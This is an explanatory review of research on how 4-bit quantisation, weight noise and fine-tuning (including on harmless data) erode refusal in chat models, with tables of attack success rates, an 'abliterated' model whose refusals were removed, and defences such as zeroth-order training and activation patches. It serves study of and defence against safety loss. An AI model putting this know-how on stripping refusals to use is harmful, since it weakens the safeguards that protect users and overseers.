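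The human labels are better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. Among the 101 pairs in which the judge had given the two replies different labels, Kaya judged only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original reply harmful in 9. That difference accounts for just 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from 50 randomly chosen pairs that represent the remaining 461 prompts. Each pair that the judge had labelled harmless in both versions stands for about 16 prompts, so a net difference of about five such pairs would account for most of the 19.4 points.

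In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way. Its 4-bit copy complied with the held-out jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original (interval 6.2 to 14.0). It stopped complying on 54 prompts and started complying on 13. The held-out prompts proved necessary for Qwen3-4B, whose 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original on the first 200 prompts but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 held-out prompts. The smaller increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

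Llama's 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), so it had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Kaya had not registered the jailbreak-style comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The drop in compliance also depended on Llama writing its own opening. When Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", compliance fell by only 1.3 points.

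Lost ability did not explain which models' behaviour shifted. Kaya measured the probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The average token became about 4% less probable in 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B and about 13% less in both Qwen models, yet Llama had the largest shift in the free start. MXFP4, a different 4-bit format, reduced the probability most in all three models but did not shift Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the forced start.

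Badkur and Dak's results suggest that likelihood is an incomplete measure of ability, and Kaya did not run a task benchmark. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop and generated the user's next message, a fault that is hard to see in an average likelihood.

### Changing the pattern but not the size

Kaya then made artificial versions of the rounding error. If rounding changes four neighbouring weights by +3, −1, +2 and −4 units, the mirrored version reverses the signs and changes them by −3, +1, −2 and +4. A shuffled version assigns the same errors to different weights, for example −1, −4, +3 and +2. A Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers, scaled to keep the total size of the change to each row of weights the same. Kaya also halved and doubled the real error. As a check, adding the unchanged error to the original weights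 reproduced both shifts.

The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to the original | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
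| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions changed behaviour by an average of +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average was clearly different from zero. The real rounding error moved behaviour 5.8 points further than that average in Qwen and 9.1 points further in Llama, with intervals well away from zero. This is evidence against the size of the error determining the direction of the change, because the random versions should then have moved each model the same way as real rounding.

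The estimated shifts changed direction with the mirrored errors, whereas reversing every sign in noise centred on zero would not change its average effect. Neither mirrored result was significant by itself, but each differed clearly from the result for the real error. In the margin model, the real error seems to push many margins the same way instead of moving each one at random.

The rescaled errors support the same conclusion. Kaya tested the error reversed in sign, at half size, at full size and at double size, and behaviour changed almost linearly across that range. The half-size error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but lowered the probability of an average token by only about 0.5%. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

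The size of an error still affects how far behaviour can move. Individual random versions shifted Llama's rate by as much as 7.3 points in one direction and 6.5 in the other, although the shifts nearly cancelled out on average. Peng and colleagues' safety basin score averages over random directions, so it could hide such differences between individual copies. Sensitivity also depends on the model and the setting. In the forced start, Qwen3-4B's rate stayed within 1.1 points of the original with each of the four errors tested: one mirrored, two shuffled and one Gaussian.

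Kaya calls the two shifts "rounding-specific", but this does not mean that rounding errors are usually worse than random ones. Kaya ran the full set of artificial errors only in the two cases where the rounded copy had already shifted, so it is unsurprising that the real error had a larger effect than any random error of the same size. The experiment does show that the pattern of a particular error determines which way refusal moves.

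Several kinds of rounding may also make Llama refuse more jailbreak prompts, for reasons that the random controls do not explain. All three shuffled errors lowered its compliance, by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. MXFP4 lowered it by 16.0 points, even though that format's errors have almost nothing in common with the default format's.

The effect varied among other 4-bit methods. AWQ left Llama's compliance about the same (+1.0 points) but reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8). Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, and it also changed refusal little in Kadadekar's audit of 51 model-format combinations. A finer version of the default format, with as many bits per weight as Q4_K_M, still made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more likely to continue harmful replies. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit copy directly with the original.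 The whole study took about 108 hours on one computer with 16 GB of memory, so such comparisons don't require a large laboratory.

Kaya warns against applying the results to 4-bit quantisation in general, since the study covers only three small models, which shifted in different directions. Kaya ran the models at temperature 0, whereas people often use higher temperatures. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only forced-start replies, so Llama's free-start result rests on automated judges. The main judge was a 4-bit model, and it undercounted harm where Kaya could check it. Six random errors give only a rough idea of what a typical change of that size does.

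### The same question for other behaviours

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found an even stronger effect of pattern on a harmless preference. They told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer pandas and had it write number sequences, then trained other copies on those numbers. The trained copies named the panda as their favourite animal with 53% to 56% probability, compared with 17% for copies trained on numbers from an ordinary model. Researchers call this kind of transfer through apparently unrelated data "subliminal learning".

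Masud and Shefa then quantised the models with two 4-bit methods whose errors differed in size by only about 4%. HQQ increased the gap between the trained copies and the controls to about 1.3 times its original size, while NF4 reduced it to about 0.3 times. When they shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original. Two separately trained copies gave similar results for the shuffles with the smallest gap (0.26 and 0.22) and the largest (1.52 and 1.58), so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain these extremes.

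A preference learned from text openly praising pandas was more stable, keeping 0.64 to 1.19 times its original strength under the same kinds of change. Refusal may resemble this preference more than the subliminal one, because developers train it openly, with written refusals. However, training lasted 9 steps for the openly trained models and 342 for the subliminal ones, so Masud and Shefa could not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the weights changed.

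The pattern of an error also matters for ordinary ability. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with random noise of equal power. On a set of science questions, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 79.9% after rounding but about 68% with either of two samples of noise. A model with 0.6 billion weights lost more accuracy from rounding than from one noise sample, but less than from the other. Random noise can thus overstate quantisation's effect on ability, although it understated the effect on refusal in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

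### Training a model to withstand damage

Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusal more robust. Ordinary safety training calculates how the loss, a measure of how far the model's replies are from the desired ones, would respond to a change in each weight. Their addition, zeroth-order optimisation, estimates this by trial. It moves the weights θ a small distance β along a random direction v, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the loss f at the two points:

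estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

Training then moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. Because the loss is measured at slightly altered weights, training tends to find weights that keep the model safe when they change slightly. Liu and colleagues first gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They then identified the layers where noise and quantisation damaged safety most and applied a few zeroth-order steps to those layers.

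The table shows how many points each perturbation added to the attack success rate on HarmBench, calculated from the rates that Liu and colleagues report.

| | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, unperturbed | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Added by 4-bit weights | 10.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Added by 4-bit weights and activations | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
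| Added by strong weight noise | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Added by moderate activation noise | 9.7 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| Added by stronger activation noise | 15.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 |

Ordinary safety training provided most of the protection against quantisation. It lowered the starting rate but barely reduced the damage from random noise, which fits Shahani and colleagues' finding that deeper safety training gave no extra protection. The zeroth-order steps reduced the damage from each perturbation by less than 3 points. They did better than the same number of additional ordinary steps, so longer training alone does not explain the improvement.

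The gains also depended on which layers the team trained. When Liu and colleagues applied zeroth-order steps without selecting layers, the attack success rate with 4-bit weights fell from 9.0% to 6.7%, but it stayed at 9.0% when they selected layers. Training without selection didn't help against strong weight noise, even though the zeroth-order method works by testing random changes to the weights.

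The zeroth-order stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, and had little effect on ability. The ordinary training had a larger effect, lowering average task accuracy from 67.8% to 66.5% and raising perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4. Even after both stages, the stronger activation noise nearly tripled the attack success rate, from 7.0% to 19.9%.

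## Fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to fit the training data, whereas noise and rounding change them without any goal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless. Training chat models on common instruction datasets made them less safe, though less so than training on harmful data. They concluded that even a model with impeccable initial safety can lose it during fine-tuning.

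Researchers have to measure separately whether fine-tuning has also impaired a model's other abilities. Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got very different results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) trained the model with LoRA on the harmless Alpaca dataset, and its score went from 68.0% to 67.9%. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, and the score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% that guessing would give.

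Safety can also fall sharply without a comparable loss of capability. When Pandey and colleagues trained the model on openly harmful examples, its average attack success rate rose from 18.8% to as much as 61.7%, while its MMLU score stayed above 66%. A capability check would have detected the damage in Guo and colleagues' Llama model but not in this one.

### Refusal after 100 harmless examples

Guo and colleagues investigated why refusal breaks so easily in two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave one copy of each model extra safety training on 256 harmful requests paired with written refusals, and another copy the same kind of training on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca and measured the ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues compiled. The table gives averages over two seeds.

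| Model and extra safety training | ASR before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
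| Qwen, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Two Llama copies had perfect baseline scores, but after training on 100 harmless examples, the one with 256 safety examples fulfilled 85.7% of the harmful requests and the one with 10,000 fulfilled 59.6%. Training on 5,000 harmless examples damaged refusal only slightly more than training on 100, and sometimes less, so most of the loss had happened by the first measurement. These results therefore can't test Springer and colleagues' prediction that early loss grows with the fourth power of training time. Training on Dolly had similar effects. Training on Alpaca also raised the ASR from 0% to 67.0% in a Llama model that had received its extra safety training through preference optimisation.

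LoRA did far less damage than training all the weights, especially with 100 examples. The original Llama model became slightly safer. But LoRA gave less protection with more data, and after 5,000 examples the same model fulfilled 44.8% of the requests.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a minority of harmless examples whose weight updates happen to conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, according to two ranking methods. With one method, the ASR after training was between 52.7% and 54.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. With the other, it was between 61.8% and 70.6%, and it was higher than with random data for the copy with 10,000 safety examples. Choosing the data carefully can reduce the loss of safety but falls far short of preventing it.

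Two further benchmarks give a rough estimate of how much of the extra safety training's effect remained after later fine-tuning. On StrongReject, the share of harmful requests the model did not help with rose from 44.8% to 90.5% after training on 10,000 safety examples, then fell to 47.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, so the model kept about 5% of the gain. On WildChat, its safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2 and then fell to 27.0, so it kept about 23%. The baseline also depends heavily on the test, since a model with the extra safety training fulfilled none of the HEx-PHI requests but about one in ten on StrongReject.

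### Is refusal more fragile than other skills?

To compare refusal with other learned behaviour, Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of both models on science questions or on recalling news articles, and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. After the Alpaca training, science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. News recall scores fell from 46.2 to 39.8 for Llama and from 39.4 to 37.9 for Qwen. These losses of 1.5 to 13.5 points are much smaller than the rises of about 60 to 86 points in the ASR of the models with extra safety training.

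However, the models already had most of these skills before the extra training. Llama answered 92.6% of the science questions correctly before training on them, and the training did not improve its score. If we count only what the extra training added, as the retained share does for safety, the skills look less durable. Qwen kept about 79% of its 7.3-point gain in recalling news but lost more than its whole 2-point gain in science, and Llama lost more than its whole 1.6-point gain in recalling news. Such small gains are too noisy to prove that the skills are as fragile as refusal. A fairer comparison would use a skill the model lacked entirely before the extra training.

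The Qwen results are better evidence than the Llama results that refusal can fail while general ability remains largely intact. The attack success rate of the Qwen copy with 256 safety examples rose from 0% to 72.4%, while its MMLU score fell by only 3.1 points. The matching Llama copy lost 14.0 points on MMLU. Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild, which fits Qwen but not Llama.

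### The routing explanation

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts output routing, their name for the last step, in which that recognition produces a refusal. Their first piece of evidence uses the Fisher information matrix, which also appears in Springer and colleagues' theory. They estimated a separate matrix for each block of weights and took its largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness, meaning how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to a small change in the block's weights in the most sensitive direction.

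For refusals, the most sensitive direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity overall, compared with 27% for science questions. Extra safety training made most layers roughly a hundred times less sharp. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then made one set of weights in the last layer 11.2 times sharper for refusals but only 1.2 times sharper for science questions.

The renewed sharpness may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. Guo and colleagues calculated it from the gradient of the log-probability of a written refusal. That gradient is close to zero when the model gives the refusal nearly all the probability, and it grows as the probability falls. A model that had stopped refusing for some other reason could therefore show the same pattern.

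The second piece of evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate states as if they were its final output. At each layer, the team calculated a version of the decision margin by subtracting the highest score of any compliance word from the highest score of any refusal word. In the safe model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, so some information favouring refusal had evidently survived. But the scores of compliance words rose earlier and further, and the average margin never became positive.

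The team also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one on the same prompt, one layer at a time. They measured the share of the difference in margin that each copy transferred:

effect = (margin after copying − margin of the receiving model) / (margin of the source model − margin of the receiving model)

Copying activations from deeper layers had a larger effect, and copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin. This is only weak evidence that the fault lies in the last layer, because the model calculates its next word directly from that activation. Replacing it would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the fault arose.

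Recovery took few safety examples, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased all of the earlier safety training. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 10 safety examples returned the ASR to 0%, and after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. Even without retraining, starting each reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000.

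Almost any model would naturally continue an apology with a refusal, though, and the team didn't test a model that had never received safety training, which might also learn to refuse from a handful of examples. The team checked the recovered models on knowledge and reading tests, which wouldn't show whether they had started refusing harmless requests. On one yes-or-no reading test, the recovered Llama copy with 10,000 safety examples scored 10.6 points lower than before recovery.

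### Does stronger safety leave more behind?

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, more safety training usually helped preserve refusal after fine-tuning, but a model's baseline score was a poor guide to how much refusal would survive. Ten comparisons cover models with different amounts of extra safety training. Eight are in the table's columns for the two families, and the other two use models with all weights trained on Dolly. In nine of the ten, the copies given 10,000 safety examples ended with a lower ASR than those given 256, although all of these copies had started at 0%. The original models had started at 6% to 7%, but they also ended with a lower ASR than the 256-example copies in nine of the ten comparisons.

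Hidden differences in margin could explain this, but not why models trained on 256 extra examples did worse than models trained on none. Brief training on refusals may have produced a perfect score through a shallow change that the next round of training easily reversed.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, varied the amount of safety training more systematically. They trained four copies of Llama-2-7B by preference optimisation, using 22,500 to 65,600 examples, which brought the ASR on 100 harmful requests to 0% or 1%. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the copy with the least safety training fulfilled 33% of the requests and the copy with the most fulfilled 15%, according to the paper's text. Its detailed results give 53% instead of 33%, and a later comparison gives 47% and 11%. The copy with the most safety training did better in all three versions, but the size of the benefit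 is uncertain. The ASR after fine-tuning also did not fall steadily as safety training increased, since it was 32% with 32,800 examples and 36% with 45,000.

The benefit did not always appear with other models and data. Perin and colleagues compared the smallest and largest amounts of safety training in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each fine-tuned on three datasets. More safety training gave a lower ASR in four of the six cases. It gave a higher ASR in Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics (22% compared with 12%) and in Llama fine-tuned on examples designed to make the model obey every instruction (84.3% compared with 69.3%). Results with those examples varied widely, and three runs on one Mistral model gave ASRs of 68%, 0% and 42%.

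Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning counteracts the few directions in which safety training had moved the weights most. If ΔW is the total change to a layer since before safety training, and P keeps only the part along those directions, they measure

R = ‖P ΔW‖ / ‖ΔW‖

With ten directions, R fell from 0.43 to 0.17 in the copy with the least safety training and from 0.39 to 0.22 in the copy with the most. These drops do not show that fine-tuning undid anything along the safety directions, because any change in other directions increases R's denominator, which would lower R even if the safety directions were untouched.

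Their defence is more informative, because it changes the model before fine-tuning. They moved the weights further along the top six safety directions and then repeated the same fine-tuning. With this adjustment, the ASR was 7% instead of 52% after training on Dolly, and 9% instead of 32% after Alpaca. A map of the ASR in the surrounding weight space showed that the ordinary model stayed safe only under small changes to its weights, while the adjusted model stayed safe under much larger ones. Both had an ASR close to 0% before fine-tuning, so the baseline test could not distinguish them. The adjustment also lowered the model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale before any fine-tuning, and the adjusted model answered some harmful requests with a bare "No".

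Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) link stronger initial refusal to more refusal after fine-tuning in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They tested an attack whose training data contain only harmless questions and answers. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 22%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 74% to 6%. Qwen kept a larger share of its initial refusal rate (22% compared with 8%) but lost more percentage points (78 compared with 68).

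The evidence for that link comes from one model in each of two families, tested on 50 requests and scored by searching the replies for refusal phrases. After fine-tuning, the models still refused 11 and 3 of the requests. The team also trained the Llama model for longer, which could explain some of the gap. In another of their experiments, which included harmful training examples, Qwen's refusal rate fell from 100% to 6% and Llama's from 82% to 4%, so Qwen started 18 percentage points higher but ended only two points higher. The three studies cover only a few small models. They support the idea that more safety training often helps, but they don't provide a way to calculate a model's refusal rate after fine-tuning from its baseline rate.

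### Refusal rates

Other experiments found much smaller losses than Guo and colleagues did. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 versions of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on harmless conversations. They used four training methods that need little compute and leave the original weights fixed. LoRA and IA³ adjust the model's internal calculations, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning add trained vectors to the input. On HEx-PHI, the share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant.

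That average combines changes in opposite directions. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve or improve safety, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning tended to reduce it. P-Tuning lowered the average score in all 11 categories of harm. The results also depended on the model. Llama-3-8B was stable, Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly, and Gemma-7B was the only one with a significant decline. Mistral-7B varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. Safety fell significantly overall in 96 further models trained on harmless programming tasks, but not significantly more than in matched models trained on conversation.

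Taraghi and colleagues removed 19 models whose conversational quality had collapsed. This avoided scoring incoherent replies but also excluded the most impaired models, so the small average is weak evidence about them. Among the remaining models, safety and quality tended to rise and fall together. The correlation was weaker or even negative for LoRA and IA³, so quality would be a poor substitute for a safety test with those methods.

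Pandey and colleagues also found little change after harmless training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on six datasets and attacked each version with three automated jailbreak methods. The average ASR was 18.8% before training and between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on general, engineering, legal or cybersecurity data. Their results by category imply that each attack covered 80 requests, so the largest of these increases for a single attack, 5 points, amounts to four requests. The two harmful datasets raised the average ASR to 42.5% and 61.7%, increases far too large to be due to chance.

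Pandey and colleagues looked for features of the data that predict the damage. ASRs were higher for models fine-tuned on datasets with more toxic text and longer answers. But the two harmful datasets had both the most toxic text and the longest answers, so six datasets are too few to separate the two effects.

The training method probably explains much, but not all, of the disagreement with Guo and colleagues, whose largest losses came from training all the weights. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on 5,000 Alpaca examples, and its refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%. Guo and colleagues also used LoRA and 5,000 Alpaca examples, but on a larger Llama model, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. They made five passes through the data, while Li and colleagues made one. The two studies also used different test prompts and scored replies differently.

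Even the baseline rates are too uncertain for a precise forecast. Taraghi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HEx-PHI before any further training. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, 16% of replies were unsafe, while with GPT-4o mini the attack success rate was 7%. Depending on the data and method, the rate after fine-tuning can be slightly lower than the baseline or more than 60 percentage points higher. A developer who knows only the baseline therefore cannot predict the new rate, though training all the weights or using harmful data is a strong reason to expect a large loss of safety.

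### Rankings

In *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning changed models' attack success rates (ASR) more than it changed how the models ranked. To test an add-on that restores safety after fine-tuning, the researchers trained five chat models on four classification and reading tasks, with 9,000 examples each, and measured the ASR on three benchmarks before and after. The table averages the results over the four tasks.

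| Model | BeaverTails, before | After | AdvBench, before | After | DirectRefusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 20.8% | 21.6% | 28.9% | 27.5% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0% | 49.0% | 21.5% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.1% | 49.6% | 24.2% | 33.7% | 32.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 43.3% | 33.5% | 37.3% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.8% | 57.0% | 36.2% | 43.5% | 40.9% | 52.5% |

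Qwen2.5-1.5B remained the least safe model on every benchmark. Llama-3-8B changed less than the Qwen models and moved from fourth safest to second on BeaverTails and DirectRefusal. GLM-4-9B moved from third to first on AdvBench. Of the 30 pairwise comparisons between models on the same benchmark, 23 kept their order.

All seven pairs that swapped were among the 14 whose baselines were within 7.5 points of each other, so for those 14 the baseline ranking predicted the later order no better than chance. All 16 pairs with wider gaps kept their order. The 7.5-point cut-off comes from these same results, which cover only five models, so it may not hold elsewhere. It does fit Guo and colleagues' experiments, where the models that swapped had started 6 to 7 points apart.

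Averages over the four tasks hide some larger differences. Qwen2.5-1.5B's attack success rate on BeaverTails was 51.9% after fine-tuning on one task and 68.5% after another. Llama-3-8B became safer than its baseline on the same benchmark after training on yes-or-no reading questions. A buyer comparing two models fine-tuned for different purposes therefore has less reason to trust the safety ranking of the original models.

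The absolute rates are doubtful because they depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, a classifier trained on BeaverTails data, gave the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models an average ASR of 43%. A second judge classified only 80 of 2,400 sampled replies, about 3%, as successful attacks. Fine-tuning also increased the number of successful attacks by this judge's count, but Wang and colleagues used it on only one of the five models, so it cannot confirm the ranking. They measured accuracy only on the tasks they had trained for, so it is unclear whether the models lost other abilities.

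In Taraghi and colleagues' experiments, 93.9% of Llama's replies and 92.1% of Gemma's were safe before fine-tuning, a difference of six prompts out of 330. After fine-tuning, Llama's safety stayed stable on average, while Gemma's declined significantly. This is another case in which a developer who treated a small gap as equal safety would not have anticipated how differently the models behaved after training.

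### Individual prompts

These experiments mostly report rates for groups of prompts, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether baseline results predict which refusals will fail. Pandey and colleagues' results by category give a minimum for the number of individual outcomes that changed. Under one of the three attacks, training on harmless Alpaca data raised the number of successful requests from 11 to 13 out of 80. Successes fell by one in cybercrime and rose by two in manipulation and one in copyright, so at least four outcomes changed, for a net increase of two. Under another attack, the number rose from 17 to 19, and at least six outcomes changed. Some of these changes may come from chance in the attacks' search for effective wording.

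The model could still lose many of its refusals in a category with a low baseline ASR. Under the first attack, the original model fulfilled none of the 14 requests about crime and one of the 12 about drugs and chemicals. After training on one of the harmful datasets, it fulfilled seven of the crime requests but still only one about drugs and chemicals.

Taraghi and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless data. Their four original models gave safe replies to 98.3% of requests for child abuse content and 91.7% of requests for adult content, two of the highest rates of any category, yet these two categories were among the three that declined most. Malware started at 67.5% and was the only category to improve significantly. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a score near 100% has almost no room to rise, but a developer still can't skip retesting the categories with the best baseline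 scores.

Testing directly whether the weakest refusals fail first would require the original model's margin on each prompt. Guo and colleagues measured margins before and after fine-tuning but reported only averages over all prompts. They found that compliance overtakes refusal on average, which could happen because the weakest refusals fail first, but could equally happen because fine-tuning increases compliance much more for some kinds of request than for others. In the second case, a list of predicted failures based on the original margins would miss many of the actual ones.

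## Fine-tuned models in circulation and the rules that cover them

In those experiments, the researchers chose the training data and tested each model before and after fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often has neither advantage, because the publisher may not say what data it used or even which version of the parent model it started from. The user then has to rely on the parent's baseline score to predict the effect of an unknown change.

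### Twelve models from Hugging Face

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared published fine-tuned models with the models they were based on. Starting in January 2026 with the four most often fine-tuned models of 1 to 2 billion weights, they collected 2,688 derivatives. They used a keyword search to select 1,298 whose model cards, the descriptions that publishers post with their models, contained words connected with fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to classify what the cards covered. By its count, 1,067 described the task, 1,060 the training method, 362 the dataset and only 147 anything related to safety.

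Those 147 cards are about 11% of those reviewed, and the share of publishers who tested the safety of their own version is probably smaller. In Han and Takahashi's list of their selected models, even a card that says refusals were removed counts as having a safety note.

Han and Takahashi picked the final models by hand from those with better-documented model cards. They wanted a range of tasks and training methods, and they chose to include some models that people had deliberately made unsafe. An average over this set can't be used to estimate what happens to a typical derivative. The set also leaves out poorly documented models, which are the ones buyers know least about.

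The main set has eight models compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four compared with Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives each model's change from its parent on scores from 0 to 100. A negative number always means that the model did worse than its parent. "Safety" combines five tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

| Model | Purpose | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
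| *Compared with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B | The model before instruction training | −17.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content safety | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
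| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| *Compared with Qwen3-1.7B* | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | Following instructions, with harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard | Guardrail model | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

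On average, safety fell by 4.9 points in the Llama group and rose by 0.7 in the Qwen group. The Llama average is misleading because one of the eight "derivatives" is the model from which Meta made the instruct version. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

Two more of the Llama models are probably listed with the wrong parent. Han and Takahashi measured how far one set of weights in each model differed from the same weights in the instruct version. The difference was 18.3% for Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, the same as for the model before instruction training, and between 0.9% and 3.8% for the other five. The publishers of these two models therefore seem to have started from the earlier model, which never had Meta's safety training. The five that started from the instruct version lost only 0.9 points of safety on average. Aegis-SFT-DPO scores 14.2 points below the instruct version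 but 3.3 above its likely real parent, so its safety data may have helped. A buyer who assumed it was the instruct model with extra safety training would still badly overestimate its safety.

The Qwen derivatives all accepted fewer harmless requests than their parent. Qwen3-1.7B-FC had the largest improvement in the table's safety column, but it had also become much less likely to help with requests of any kind.

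Models that lost more general ability also tended to lose more safety. The rank correlation between the two losses in the table is 0.90 for the Llama group, 0.80 for the Qwen group and 0.70 for the five Llama models with the right parent. This gives some support for using capability as a rough guide. The exception, Abliterated, is the model that matters most to a buyer. It kept its general ability best of the Llama models, but its publisher had set out to remove its refusals. General ability is also hard to measure in models this small. The original Llama scored only 16.9 out of 100, and Han and Takahashi treat that score as a weak measure.

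Differences of a few points between the safety scores in the table mean little. Three language models judged each reply, and the majority label counted. All three agreed on only 22.4% of nearly 276,000 replies, less than the 25% expected from three judges choosing between two labels at random. A separate judge agreed well with the majority on HarmBench, but there were no human labels. Abliterated also lost only 1.9 points, which is suspiciously little for a model made to stop refusing. Every model received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and this may have hidden losses that would appear without it.

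Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. Average safety rose by 1.4 points for the Llama derivatives and fell by 2.3 for the Qwen derivatives, while general ability fell by 13.4 and 8.5 points respectively.

### Adding refusals back

Han and Takahashi then tried to repair the derivatives without retraining them. Using the parent, they subtracted its average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, which gave a direction v for each block of layers. They then changed certain weight matrices W in the derivative by

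ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

The term vᵀW is the part of the layer's output that lies along v. With λ = 0.2, the patch makes that part 20% larger and leaves the rest unchanged. The same patch can be applied to every model derived from the same parent.

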